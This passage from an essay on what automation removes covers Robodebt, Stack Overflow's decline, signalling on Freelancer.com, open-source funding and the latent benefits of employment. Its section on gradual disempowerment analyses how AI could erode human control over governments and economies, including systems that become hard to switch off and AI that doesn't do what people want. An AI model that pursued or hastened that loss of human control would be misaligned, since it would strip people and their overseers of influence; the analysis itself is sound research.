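Other hospitals had better results. At Seattle Children's Hospital, Del Beccaro and colleagues (2006) compared the 13 months before a similar change in the intensive care unit with the 13 months after. Mortality fell from 4.22% to 3.46%, which could have been due to chance. Longhurst and colleagues (2010) found that adjusted monthly mortality across Stanford's children's hospital fell by 20% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 40%). Both hospitals had bought their systems from the same supplier as Pittsburgh.

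The results most likely depended on how each hospital introduced the system. Seattle had prepared standard sets of orders for intensive care, so doctors didn't have to build each one in an emergency. Stanford switched in 2007 and could learn from Pittsburgh's published experience. *Lessons from "unexpected increased mortality after implementation"* (Sittig, Ash and Zhang, 2006) had already drawn practical lessons from the Pittsburgh case for hospitals planning the same change. The loss at Pittsburgh was probably avoidable, and much of it may have come from decisions made alongside the software, such as where to keep the drugs.

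But the studies don't isolate the effect of implementation. Pittsburgh's figures cover only transferred children, many of whom needed urgent treatment, and five months is too short to even out seasonal illness. Stanford's figures cover the whole hospital, so the average could hide a rise in deaths among a small group of emergency patients. Stanford's fall in mortality may also have had other causes, since hospitals improve many things over several years.

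The doctors at Pittsburgh found the problem quickly because they examined deaths as well as medication errors, and Han and colleagues recommended that other hospitals do the same. Counting errors alone could make a system look safer or more dangerous than it was. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarised a study of order entry for children in which fewer serious medication errors reached patients, but the total number of injuries caused by drugs did not fall.

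### Robodebt

Hospital staff could still speak up when something went wrong. Under Robodebt, an Australian debt-recovery scheme, officials had much less chance to stop a mistake, even when they recognised it.

Centrelink, Australia's welfare agency, pays many benefits according to what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015 it compared the income people had reported with annual figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't supply evidence such as payslips, its system spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period it covered, often a whole year, and calculated a debt.

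Suppose a student earned $26,000 in six months and then spent six months on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives $1,000 per fortnight, so she appears to have concealed $13,000 during the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. The arithmetic is correct, but her benefit depended on what she actually earned in each fortnight.

Officials had sometimes used averages before, but they normally treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate and could ask the employer for pay records. The scheme passed this work to recipients, some of whom had to find payslips from several years earlier. This let it raise far more debts with far fewer staff, and the government had already included the savings in its budget. The objective didn't include the chance that an official would look at the student's record and realise she had earned all the money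 before she went on benefits.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers had advised that averaging income didn't fit the legislation. By early 2017, a few months after a large expansion of the scheme, recipients were protesting publicly and frontline staff had raised objections inside the agency. The government didn't stop relying on averaged income alone until November 2019. It later agreed to repay more than $700 million.

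Robodebt's victims knew almost immediately what they had lost, whereas in the coal mines people took decades to find out. But the victims and the staff who agreed with them had no power to stop the scheme. Under the old procedure, an official who doubted a debt could decline to raise it until she had seen the pay records. The government would have needed thousands of these officials to go along with income averaging, but automating the calculation made their agreement unnecessary.

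Officials with the power to refuse might not have prevented the injustice, because they would also have had to be willing to use it. People designed Robodebt, approved it and defended it for years, and some of them had seen the legal advice. Officials who process cases by hand can also be careless or prejudiced, and a program that applied the law correctly might treat claimants better than they do.

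### Gradual disempowerment

Governments have always needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this dependence is one of the main reasons why governments serve people at all, and that the same is true of economies and cultures. If AI removed the dependence, people could lose their influence over all three without any sudden takeover by machines. The argument has six premises:

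1. Economies, governments and other large systems currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
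5. The systems affect one another, so a company that gains economic power can use it to change the law.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people may end up unable to command resources or influence events, possibly to the point where they can't meet their basic needs.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% for over a century. The economic part of the argument is that companies make coffee for people because people have money to spend, and most of them have money because they work. If AI did the work, the money would by default go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to make coffee.

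Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on historical research that links this need to the spread of schooling and political rights, since a state that wanted a productive workforce and a willing army had to offer something in return. Even a dictator has to avoid antagonising his security forces, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. A government that drew its tax revenue from automated work and used automated police could offer people less and worry less about refusal.

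Institutions as a whole could become less and less responsive to people's wishes even if every system did exactly what its operator requested, as Robodebt's calculation did. As in the hotel doorman example, a government's responsiveness would be a by-product of its need for people, and it would fade when something else met that need.

One popular remedy, having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, could make matters worse. People could buy coffee, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to politics.

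#### Evidence from oil states

No country has yet replaced most of its workers with AI. The nearest comparison is a *rentier state*, which gets most of its revenue from a source such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues cite research finding that such states depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal.

*Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, uses the same comparison but overstates it. It claims that most citizens of resource-rich states live in abject poverty, and includes Saudi Arabia and Oman among its examples. Both countries have high average incomes and extensive public services. They are better evidence that a government can meet people's material needs while giving them little say.

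Researchers also disagree about whether oil causes the lack of democracy in oil states. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make governments more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, once governments had taken over revenue that foreign companies used to keep. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. If oil is a good guide to AI, the effect probably depends on who collects the money and how strong a country's institutions already are. Oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries, so they show only part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

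#### Law, votes and property

A retired person can vote, own a house and sue a company without working. Governments often take great care to please pensioners. This may suggest that people could stop working and keep control through the rights they already have.

The example of pensioners is weaker than it looks, because they live among people who work. Workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and they staff the courts that protect a pensioner's house. We don't know whether the same rights would survive if almost nobody's work were needed. They might, because laws and customs often outlast the conditions that produced them, and people could use their votes to strengthen their other rights while they still have economic influence.

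There is good reason to doubt that people who own AI companies would automatically stay in charge during rapid growth, although their position looks more secure because they can live on the profits and decide what the companies do. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution rich and powerful but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is weaker evidence for the worst outcome, since many aristocratic families lost influence but stayed wealthy for generations. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people live comfortably but matter less and less, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to get necessities.

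Legal scholars have begun to consider how ownership might work in practice. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes corporations that AI systems operate and humans own, and considers the objection that these would speed up human disempowerment. It answers that the returns from automating work will go somewhere whatever the law says, and that other kinds of disempowerment will need political remedies. This may be a fair defence, but it accepts that property law alone won't keep people in control.

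The right to vote is of little use if voters can't carry out what they decide. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep full legal authority over a system, and physical access to its off switch, but still find it very hard to switch the system off because the organisation has no other way to do the work. A parliament could face the same problem with automated hospitals or tax collection. The paper suggests keeping independent backup systems and people with the necessary expertise, and testing the transition to them before anyone needs it. This problem seems easier to solve than the loss of a government's motives, because a country can check whether its backup works.

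#### Will people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the different criticism that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it down. People notice what is happening, form movements and fight back, and they may do so before the technology arrives. In his view, a society that slid towards catastrophe without serious opposition would be historically unusual, and a major social conflict is more likely than a smooth decline.

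The smaller cases partly support him. Miners reinvented their old way of working, and people pursued under Robodebt protested, went to court and won. But the Australian government continued the scheme for almost three years after the protests began, even in a democracy with a free press and independent courts. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to become harder as automation spreads, because governments could use AI to predict and suppress unrest, and companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, since strikes and votes can work as they have before if people organise while employers and governments still need them.

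Two papers from 2026 suggest that this period could be shorter than employment figures imply. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) presents a mathematical model of an economy financed partly by workers' savings. In the model, it can be optimal to start reducing dependence on those savings while they are still useful, in anticipation of lower wages later. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar process inside institutions, where managers bypass human judgement because they regard it as slow and expensive, which leaves the institution less able to exercise judgement the next time. Bainbridge made much the same point about individual operators. Neither 2026 paper establishes how quickly this would happen in a real economy or government.

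Another critic doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate problem. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the most convincing versions either involve AI systems that don't do what people want or end with a few people holding power. If AI systems faithfully serve their owners, somebody still has the power, and the danger is an old one. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition can force the owners too to act in ways that nobody would choose, since a company or country that kept people involved might lose to one that didn't. The distinction affects what to do, because limits on concentrated ownership could help against a small ruling group but wouldn't stop many competing companies from each cutting people out.

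Evidence about individuals can't settle this either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use language models, warns that deferring to an AI is disempowering only if the person ends up with a distorted picture of reality or values that aren't really her own. It also suggests that such effects could add up if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone because the teams are faster or more capable, even when their work departs from human values.

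*Position* proposes a *token tax*, a tax on the use of AI, and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the timing makes sense, but the tax is itself risky because it would give governments a large income that doesn't depend on citizens' work. A law that paid the money directly to citizens and made the payments difficult to withdraw would reduce the risk, but a court would still have to enforce it against the government.

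## Benefits to outsiders: signals of effort and shared knowledge

The Baltimore doctors and Pittsburgh nurses worked in the hospitals that changed, but a task can also benefit people who take no part in it, such as an employer who reads a carefully written application or a programmer who finds a stranger's solution to her problem. Economists call an effect on outsiders an *externality*. Someone who automates the task has little reason to count this benefit, because other people lose it.

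### What a letter proves

A job application letter describes the applicant. If it took time to write, it also shows that she wanted this particular job enough to spend the time. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a cost can make such a signal believable. A letter separates serious from casual applicants if

*C*₁ < *B* < *C*₂

where *B* is the benefit of sending it, *C*₁ is what it costs a serious applicant and *C*₂ is what it costs a casual one.

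Suppose 20 serious and 80 casual applicants want a job. The employer has time for 20 interviews, and an interview is worth $100 to any applicant. A serious applicant already knows the employer's business, so a tailored letter takes $40 worth of her time. A casual applicant would have to research the business first, so a letter would take $150 worth of his time. Writing to get an interview would gain her $60 but lose him $50, so only the serious applicants write, and the employer interviews all 20.

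Now suppose a program cuts the costs to $1 and $2. All 100 applicants send tailored letters, and the employer picks 20 at random. A letter now brings a one-in-five chance of an interview, worth $20 on average. That is far more than the letter costs, so nobody gains by refusing to send one. On average, only four of the 20 interviews go to serious applicants, even if every letter is better written than before.

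The applicants as a group are better off, because the value of the time they spend on letters falls from $800 to $180. But a serious applicant's average gain drops from $60 to $19, while a casual applicant's rises from nothing to $18. The employer loses 16 interviews with serious applicants. The program does more harm than good only if each of those interviews was worth more than about $39 to the employer.

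### Proposals on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short digital jobs. They studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application consisted of a price and a short written proposal.

They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job. It checked, for example, whether the worker had read the details, avoided stock phrases and understood what the employer wanted. If a proposal was almost identical to another by the same worker, they set its tailoring scores to zero. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other. The website's records also showed how long workers took to apply after opening a job post.

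Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employers valued tailored proposals. Raising a proposal's tailoring score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting her bid by $26, when the average bid was about $149. Workers who spent more time on their proposals tended to score higher and were more likely to finish the job successfully.

These relationships weakened sharply or disappeared once language models were widely used. Employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the worker they hired would complete the job. Among proposals written with Freelancer.com's own AI writing tool, introduced in April 2023, the better-tailored ones tended to come from workers who had spent less time on them.

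To estimate what this does to hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and removed the proposals, so that employers saw only prices and workers' records. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often, and wages fell by 5%. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they struggled to compete on price alone.

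The loss here fell mostly on the workers, rather than on the employer as in the invented example. Workers' total gain from the market shrank by 4%, even though they no longer spent any time on proposals. Employers gained very slightly, because lower wages more than made up for less able hires.

The 19% and 14% come from a simulation, and nobody has counted how many able people lost work. In the real market after ChatGPT, the average winning bid fell from $113 to $108, close to the simulated fall in wages, but the share of jobs completed was 99% of its earlier level. That completion rate suggests the market didn't fill with incompetent programmers, although AI may have helped weaker programmers finish the work, and a completed job isn't necessarily a good one.

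### More submissions than anyone can check

When applications are easier to write, people also send more of them. On Freelancer.com, the average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and an application's chance of success fell by more than half. An employer who stops reading applications can still choose a worker by price and reputation, but other recipients can't so easily ignore what people send them.

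The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data over networks, relies on outsiders to report security flaws. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, said in 2025 that 20% of these reports were AI-generated "slop" (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026, *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*). Volunteers spent hours investigating flaws that did not exist.

Writing a plausible report used to take some knowledge of the code, and that effort filtered out many bad reports before curl's volunteers had to read them. A language model can now write one in seconds, but a volunteer still has to check it against the code. She can't discard reports just because they look machine-written, since one of them may describe a flaw that an attacker could use. Stenberg's figure also means that four in five reports were not slop, so closing the channel would shut out people who were trying to help.

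### People the old signals shut out

Relying on a signal that takes effort to send also harms some able people. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the correlation between a proposal's score and the worker's ability was 0.55 before ChatGPT. The score therefore accounted for only about 30% of the variation in ability (0.55²), and many able people must have sent weak proposals. The true number may be even higher, because Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from workers' prices and the time they spent. This method would probably underestimate the ability of a gifted programmer who wrote her proposals quickly.

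Many of these workers lived in India or Pakistan, and the job descriptions were all in English. A good coder who writes English badly has good reason to welcome a program that gets her past a writing test. If such people gain enough, losing the signal may be fair to them even if employers choose less well on average.

Employers can also look for new signals. A short paid trial or a live conversation about the code would test the work more directly than a letter did. But like the letter, the test must cost serious applicants less than it is worth to them, and casual applicants more. In the invented example, a test that took $40 of a serious applicant's time and $150 of a casual one's would restore both the old result and the old expense.

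Reputation is easier to check, but it was a poor substitute on Freelancer.com. Workers' records and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability estimated with the model. Relying on records would also disadvantage people who had never won a job there, and they sent 21% of applications after ChatGPT's release, up from 13% before. For curl, maintainers might do better to ask for a small program that triggers the reported flaw, which they could run before reading anything else.

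### Answers left in public

A programmer who posts a question on Stack Overflow, a website for programming questions, only wants to fix her own code, but anyone can read the question and its answers for years afterwards. If she asks a chatbot in private instead, she leaves no public record, even when the chatbot gives her a better answer.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, measured this loss early. Weekly posts to Stack Overflow, counting both questions and answers, fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. To separate ChatGPT's effect from anything that affected all such websites, they compared Stack Overflow with four others. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had trouble getting access to ChatGPT, and two were mathematics sites, where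 ChatGPT was still weak.

Compared with those four sites, activity on Stack Overflow was down about 25% after six months, and 15% on average over the whole period. The true effect may have been larger, since some people on the comparison sites probably used ChatGPT too. The fall was steepest for the most widely used programming languages, for which the model had the most training data.

Less than four years after ChatGPT's release, very few people ask questions on Stack Overflow. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) takes its count from the site's public database.

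| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016, the busiest year | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The July count of 1,442 was about a third higher than June's 1,076, but still less than 1% of the peak in March 2014. The figures exclude deleted questions, so they probably understate the earlier years. They also don't measure how many people still read the old answers.

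AI can't account for the whole decline. Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the number of questions peaked long before generative AI, and that a moderators' strike in 2023 and changes in the site's rules also affected it. Users had complained for years that moderators were hostile and closed reasonable questions, as Techzine's *What does the drought at Stack Overflow teach us?* also describes. This gave people a reason to leave, and chatbots were probably an alternative. The comparison with other websites makes it likely that AI had a substantial effect in the first six months, but it can't show how much each cause has contributed since then.

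### Whether the missing questions matter

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no sign that the site had lost only beginners' questions it had already answered, a loss that would do little harm. Users' votes on posts, a rough measure of quality, hardly changed, and experienced users cut their posting about as much as newcomers did.

Other research is more reassuring. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites studies in which newer users accounted for most of the decline and the remaining questions were more complex. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) examined more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025 and found that easy ones fell sharply, mainly on topics with plenty of existing data, while difficult ones became more common. Since so few questions were left by 2025, difficult ones probably grew as a share of the total rather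 than in number. A larger share also doesn't help someone much with a tool that appeared last year if hardly anyone has asked about it.

People still ask one another for help in some places. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) studied communities on Reddit, a discussion website, whose questions a language model could answer directly. It found no decline relative to other communities in the six months after ChatGPT's release, and its estimate ruled out any decline above 3.4%. Some other researchers have reported declines on Reddit, and six months is a short time. However, Stack Overflow had already lost a quarter of its activity by then. People may go to Reddit partly for the conversation.

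In October 2026, Stack Overflow's senior vice-president of community replied that people who predict the site's demise are mistaking a change in how people reach knowledge for the loss of that knowledge, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). The old answers are still online, and language models trained on them can explain them to people who would never have found the right page.

Stack Overflow's business has done better than its public forum. Techzine reports that the combined revenue of Stack Overflow and GoodHabitz, a training company with the same owner, grew by 12% to $95 million, mainly because of Stack Overflow. About 20,000 organisations use its private product, Stack Internal, to share knowledge among their staff. This may preserve much of the benefit for those organisations, but a student or a competitor can't read what their staff write.

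### Software without visitors

The curl project is open source, meaning that anyone may read, use and change its code for free. Many maintainers of such software benefit indirectly when programmers read the documentation, because a reader may notice a paid version, hire the maintainer or report a bug. In *vibe coding*, a person tells an AI agent what she wants and the agent writes the software, choosing which open-source packages to use, and she may never learn which ones it chose.

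Downloads of Tailwind CSS, a package for designing web pages, have kept rising. But its creator said in 2026 that visits to its documentation were down about 40% since early 2023 and revenue was down nearly 80%.

Koren and colleagues model what happens if this becomes widespread. In the model, a developer puts work into building a package before knowing how good it will be, then releases it only if she expects the reward from users to outweigh the work of documenting and maintaining it. AI reduces the work of building by making other people's packages easier to use, but it also reduces her reward, because users who work through an agent don't visit.

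Let *v* be the share of use that goes through agents. Her reward per user is then proportional to 1 − *v*, while the usefulness of existing software to her is multiplied by

(1 − *v*)^(−1/θ)

where θ measures how readily people switch between using a package directly and using it through an agent. Koren and colleagues set θ to 3. If 70% of use goes through agents, existing software becomes about 1.49 times as useful, but it is only one ingredient in building a package, so the building cost falls by just 12%. The reward falls by 70%. To keep as many developers building packages as before, it could fall by only about 11%.

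Under these assumptions the number of released packages also falls by 70%. Their average quality drops by about 5%, and users end up roughly 36% worse off despite having better tools. Agent users would have to contribute at least 84% as much per person as direct users do to keep the number of developers from falling.

The result depends on who uses the agents. If only developers use them and everyone else still visits the packages directly, then in the model the number of developers rises, software improves and users are better off. This may resemble the early stage of adoption.

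The strongest assumption Koren and colleagues make is that maintainers' rewards come entirely from direct visits. Organisations contribute about $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly through their employees' time, and some of that support would continue if nobody read the instructions. Koren and colleagues also had no direct estimate of how easily one package can replace another, so they used one from research on video games. Their results are more convincing about how a loss could happen than about how large it will be.

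They propose that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers according to how often agents use each package, much as Spotify pays musicians. This looks feasible because agents already record which packages they load. It would replace maintainers' lost income but not the information they get from bug reports. Agents could send bug reports too, but when reports take no effort to write, volunteers can be flooded with worthless ones, as happened at curl.

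### When everyone draws on a shared stock

Private use of AI could also reduce the knowledge that AI depends on. Suppose that each year programmers post 1,000 useful public answers and a tenth of all existing ones go out of date. The number of current answers would settle at 10,000. If nine in ten of those programmers start asking a chatbot instead, they post only 100 new answers a year. About 6,300 current answers remain after five years, and the number eventually approaches 1,000. For most of this period, each programmer can still get quicker help from the chatbot, and no single programmer could stop the decline by posting answers.

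Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar published a model of this kind of decline in 2026, which Kallel (2026) summarises in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. In the model, people need both general knowledge, which everyone shares and which builds up slowly, and knowledge of their own situation. Each kind makes the other more useful. When people make an effort to learn about their own situation, they also add a little to general knowledge.

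In the model, AI agents can supply knowledge about a person's situation without adding to the shared stock of knowledge. People then make less effort, and the stock shrinks. This makes further effort less rewarding, so people may cut back again. If their effort responds strongly enough, society can settle at a low level of shared knowledge, called *knowledge collapse*. A more accurate AI therefore doesn't always leave people better off.

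Kallel warns that popular summaries overstate the model's results and that collapse isn't guaranteed. The feedback weakens if people keep learning for other reasons, or if the AI returns what they learn to the public stock of knowledge. The fall in posts on Stack Overflow fits the first step of the argument, but it doesn't show that programmers now know less or that general knowledge is shrinking.

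A related model, in Battu's *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (2026), concerns the ability to find new solutions when circumstances change. AI often removes the search and failed attempts that come before an answer, but Battu writes that "the omitted steps are not always waste". These steps maintain people's ability to deal with unfamiliar problems and can leave others with a record of what didn't work. Users who count only their own gains will then remove more of this exploration than is good for everyone.

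Battu represents the ability to adapt as a stock between 0 and 1. Exploration renews the stock more effectively when it is already high, because skilled colleagues and established routines help people learn. With Battu's illustrative numbers, the stock settles at about 0.95 without AI and 0.71 when AI use is at half its maximum. At about 58% of the maximum, it settles at 0.5, and with any more AI use it falls towards zero. If it falls below about 0.05, removing the AI no longer restores it, and people have to rebuild it through training or apprenticeship.

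The sudden drop comes from the assumption that ability is hard to rebuild once it is low, and Battu did not fit the numbers to any real workplace. More AI could instead raise the stock if it increased exploration, for example by offering competing explanations and asking the user to test them.

*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* points out that AI could similarly help members of public forums answer a wider range of one another's questions. Evidence from GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, is less encouraging so far. *Coding Alone?* found that developers' output had become less closely tied to their participation in public exchanges there. Contact across projects and with new people had declined more moderately, and other channels may have replaced some of it.

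Some of the missing knowledge may now be in the records of private conversations with chatbots. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that the companies that run the models own these records and could use them to improve their products, while competitors have less new public material to learn from. A programmer who solves a hard problem with a chatbot can still publish the solution, but that is now an extra task after her code works.

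## What the activity did for the people who performed it

An activity can benefit the person who performs it in ways other than its product, her pay and any skill she builds. It may keep her fit, or make her feel useful to her family. Her employer has little reason to record such benefits, and she may not know about them herself.

### London's bus conductors

Around 1950, a London double-decker bus had a driver, who sat all day, and a conductor, who went up and down the stairs collecting fares. Morris, Heady and colleagues (1953), in *Coronary heart-disease and physical activity of work*, compared heart disease in the two jobs. *Exercise and the heart*, a review of early research, reports that the study covered 31,000 male transport workers aged 35 to 65 and that the conductors climbed 500 to 750 steps a day. According to *Sedentary Behaviour*, the conductors had 1.9 cases of heart disease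 per 1,000 men each year and the drivers 2.7.

The conductors' rate of heart disease was about 30% lower than the drivers'. If the difference stayed constant, it would amount to 24 fewer cases among 1,000 men over 30 years. The bus company employed conductors to sell tickets, and their job description did not mention protection from heart disease. If machines had sold the tickets, the company would still have collected its fares and recorded no loss in its accounts.

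But the men had not been randomly assigned to their jobs. Stouter men may have preferred to drive, in which case drivers would have had more heart disease in any job. *Physique of London busmen; epidemiology of uniforms* (Heady, Morris and Raffle, 1956) examined this possibility using the men's uniform sizes and found that drivers had larger waists. Years of sitting could have caused that, so the uniforms of recruits, who had not yet started driving, are more informative. If new drivers were already stouter, part of their extra risk predated the job. According to *Recreational Physical Activity as an Independent Predictor of Multivariable Cardiovascular Disease Risk*, Morris couldn't separate the effect of a large waist from that of inactivity.

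Drivers also had to cope with traffic, which might harm the heart through stress. Morris's figures for postal workers help address this possibility, because they compare two groups who didn't drive buses. Those who delivered the post on foot or by bicycle had 1.8 cases per 1,000 a year, compared with 2.4 among telephonists and clerks. But these workers had also chosen their jobs, so the comparison does less to answer the objection about selection.

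### Physical work in general

Later research makes it harder to treat the conductors as typical. *The physical activity health paradox* (Quinn, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that leisure-time exercise is consistently associated with better health, while physical activity at work has mixed results. In a 2018 analysis of 17 studies by Coenen and colleagues, men with very active jobs were 18% more likely to die during follow-up than men with inactive ones (95% confidence interval 5% to 34%). Women with active jobs were 10% less likely to die, a difference that could be due to chance.

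One possible explanation is that much physical work goes on for hours at low intensity with little rest, which may keep a worker's blood pressure raised without making her fitter. A conductor climbed stairs in short bursts, which is closer to exercise than lifting boxes or standing at a counter all day. Poverty, smoking and stress could also account for some of the harm, since people in heavy jobs often differ from office workers in these ways. The measurements are also weak. In a Swedish study of 807 people, workers' own reports of their activity at work showed no clear link with heart disease, but when researchers measured it with devices, the more active workers had less than half the risk.

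Quinn and colleagues conclude that physical activity is probably less beneficial at work than in leisure time. Automating physical work could therefore remove a hidden benefit in one job and a hidden harm in another.

Church, Thomas and colleagues (2011), in *Trends over 5 Decades in U.S. Occupation-Related Physical Activity*, estimated how much the physical effort in American jobs had fallen. They gave each industry a typical intensity in METs, such as 3.0 for manufacturing and 1.5 for office-based services, where 1 MET is roughly the energy a person uses while sitting still. They then averaged these scores over the workforce in each year and multiplied the average by an eight-hour day and by body weight.

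On this estimate, men used 140 fewer calories a day at work in 2008 than in 1960, and women 124 fewer. The share of jobs that needed at least moderate effort fell from 48% to 20%. This second result is fragile because moderate effort begins at 3.0 METs, and a slightly lower score for factory work would have moved almost a third of 1960s jobs out of the moderate group. The calorie estimate doesn't depend on that cut-off.

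Church and colleagues also calculated how the change would affect people's weight if they kept eating as before. Men aged 40 to 50 weighed 76.9 kg on average in the early 1960s. The model predicted 89.7 kg by 2003–06, close to the actual average of 91.8 kg. But other researchers have calculated that people's larger food intake explains most or all of the weight gain, and the two causes can't each account for nearly all of it. The model was also less accurate for women, predicting more weight than they actually gained between 1971 and 1994.

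Nobody in this research measured how hard anyone worked. Church and colleagues kept each industry's score fixed over time, so they counted jobs moving from factories to offices but missed machines that made the same factory job lighter, and may have underestimated the total loss of effort. They also can't tell from these figures how much of the loss automation caused, because factories close for other reasons.

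People can make up for this loss outside work. Church and colleagues estimate that 150 minutes of moderate exercise a week would have been enough, but only one American in four reported doing that much, and the share measured with motion sensors was one in 20. *Time trends in physical activity in the Tromsø study* reports that in Tromsø, Norway, the share of people with sedentary jobs rose from 35% in 1979–80 to 57% in 2015–16. The share who exercised almost every day also rose, from 19% in 2007–08 to 28% in 2015–16. Some people evidently replace the activity, but we can't tell from these figures whether they are the ones who now sit at work.

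### What people lose with a job

Exercise is fairly easy to get elsewhere once people know they need it. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda thought the psychological benefits of employment were much harder to replace. In the early 1930s, she and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large employer, a textile factory, had closed. The villagers had unlimited free time, and many lost the ability to organise it.

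Jahoda later drew on Merton's distinction between manifest and latent functions. The manifest function of a job is to provide an income. She listed five latent ones:

- *Time structure*: a job divides up the day and the week.
- *Social contact*: it brings people together with others outside their family.
- *Collective purpose*: it lets them feel useful as part of something larger than themselves.
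- *Status*: other people respect them for having it.
- *Activity*: it makes them do things that they might not do if left to themselves.

She accepted that hobbies and voluntary work provide some of the same benefits, but believed that only employment provides all of them regularly enough to keep most people well.

*Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) combined 106 studies of this theory. The first column of figures below shows how much more of each benefit employed people reported than unemployed people, in standard deviations. The second shows how strongly each benefit predicted mental health with the others held constant.

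| Benefit | Gap between employed and unemployed | Weight in predicting mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Adequate money | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.05 |

Together, the six factors explained 19% of the variation in mental health. Money had the largest weight, which matters when people argue that work is about more than pay. Activity and contact added very little once the other four were accounted for.

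The evidence is weaker for Jahoda's claim that nothing else can replace employment. Homemakers reported only slightly fewer of the latent benefits than employed people (a gap of 0.25), and the difference could be due to chance. Students were also close to employed people. Paul and colleagues reply that education resembles work, and that many modern homemakers are on leave from a job and still feel attached to it. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any activity that provides the benefits can then count as similar to employment.

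Retired people had a much larger gap, of 0.70. They reported less contact and activity than employed people, though their age and health could partly explain this. The comparison also doesn't show that they were unhappy.

Part of the harm seems to come from how others regard the unemployed, who were 0.94 below employed people in status. Students, homemakers and retired people, taken together, were only 0.11 below. If automation left most adults without jobs, joblessness might no longer carry much shame. People might still lose time structure, since Paul and colleagues found that all these groups combined had less of it than employed people.

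All of this evidence compares people who already differ. Depression can cause people to lose their jobs, and people who lose their jobs also lose the income. To separate the effect of work from the effect of money, researchers have to randomly assign people to receive one or the other.

### Paid work in a refugee camp

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) studied 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. They had fled mass killings in Myanmar, could not legally take formal jobs, and had about eight hours of leisure a day, much of it idle. At the start of the study, 78% of them screened positive for depression.

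The researchers randomly assigned 149 blocks of the camps, with five participants in each, to one of three groups for eight weeks. The control group received 50 taka (about $0.60) a week for answering a short survey. The cash group received 450 taka a week for answering the same survey. The work group earned 150 taka a day for an average of three days a week, the same total as the cash group.

Workers walked around the block four times a day and recorded what 15 neighbours were doing, by making marks under pictures of activities such as cooking or sitting idle. The job took about two and a half hours a day and required no reading. The researchers told workers that aid organisations needed the information to provide better services. Each week at least 98% of workers completed the task, and after the first few weeks only about 5% made mistakes.

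The table shows how far each group ended up above the control group. The separate measures are in standard deviations, and positive numbers are improvements.

| Outcome | Work | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index of well-being | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Depression | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Stress | 0.24 | 0.06 |
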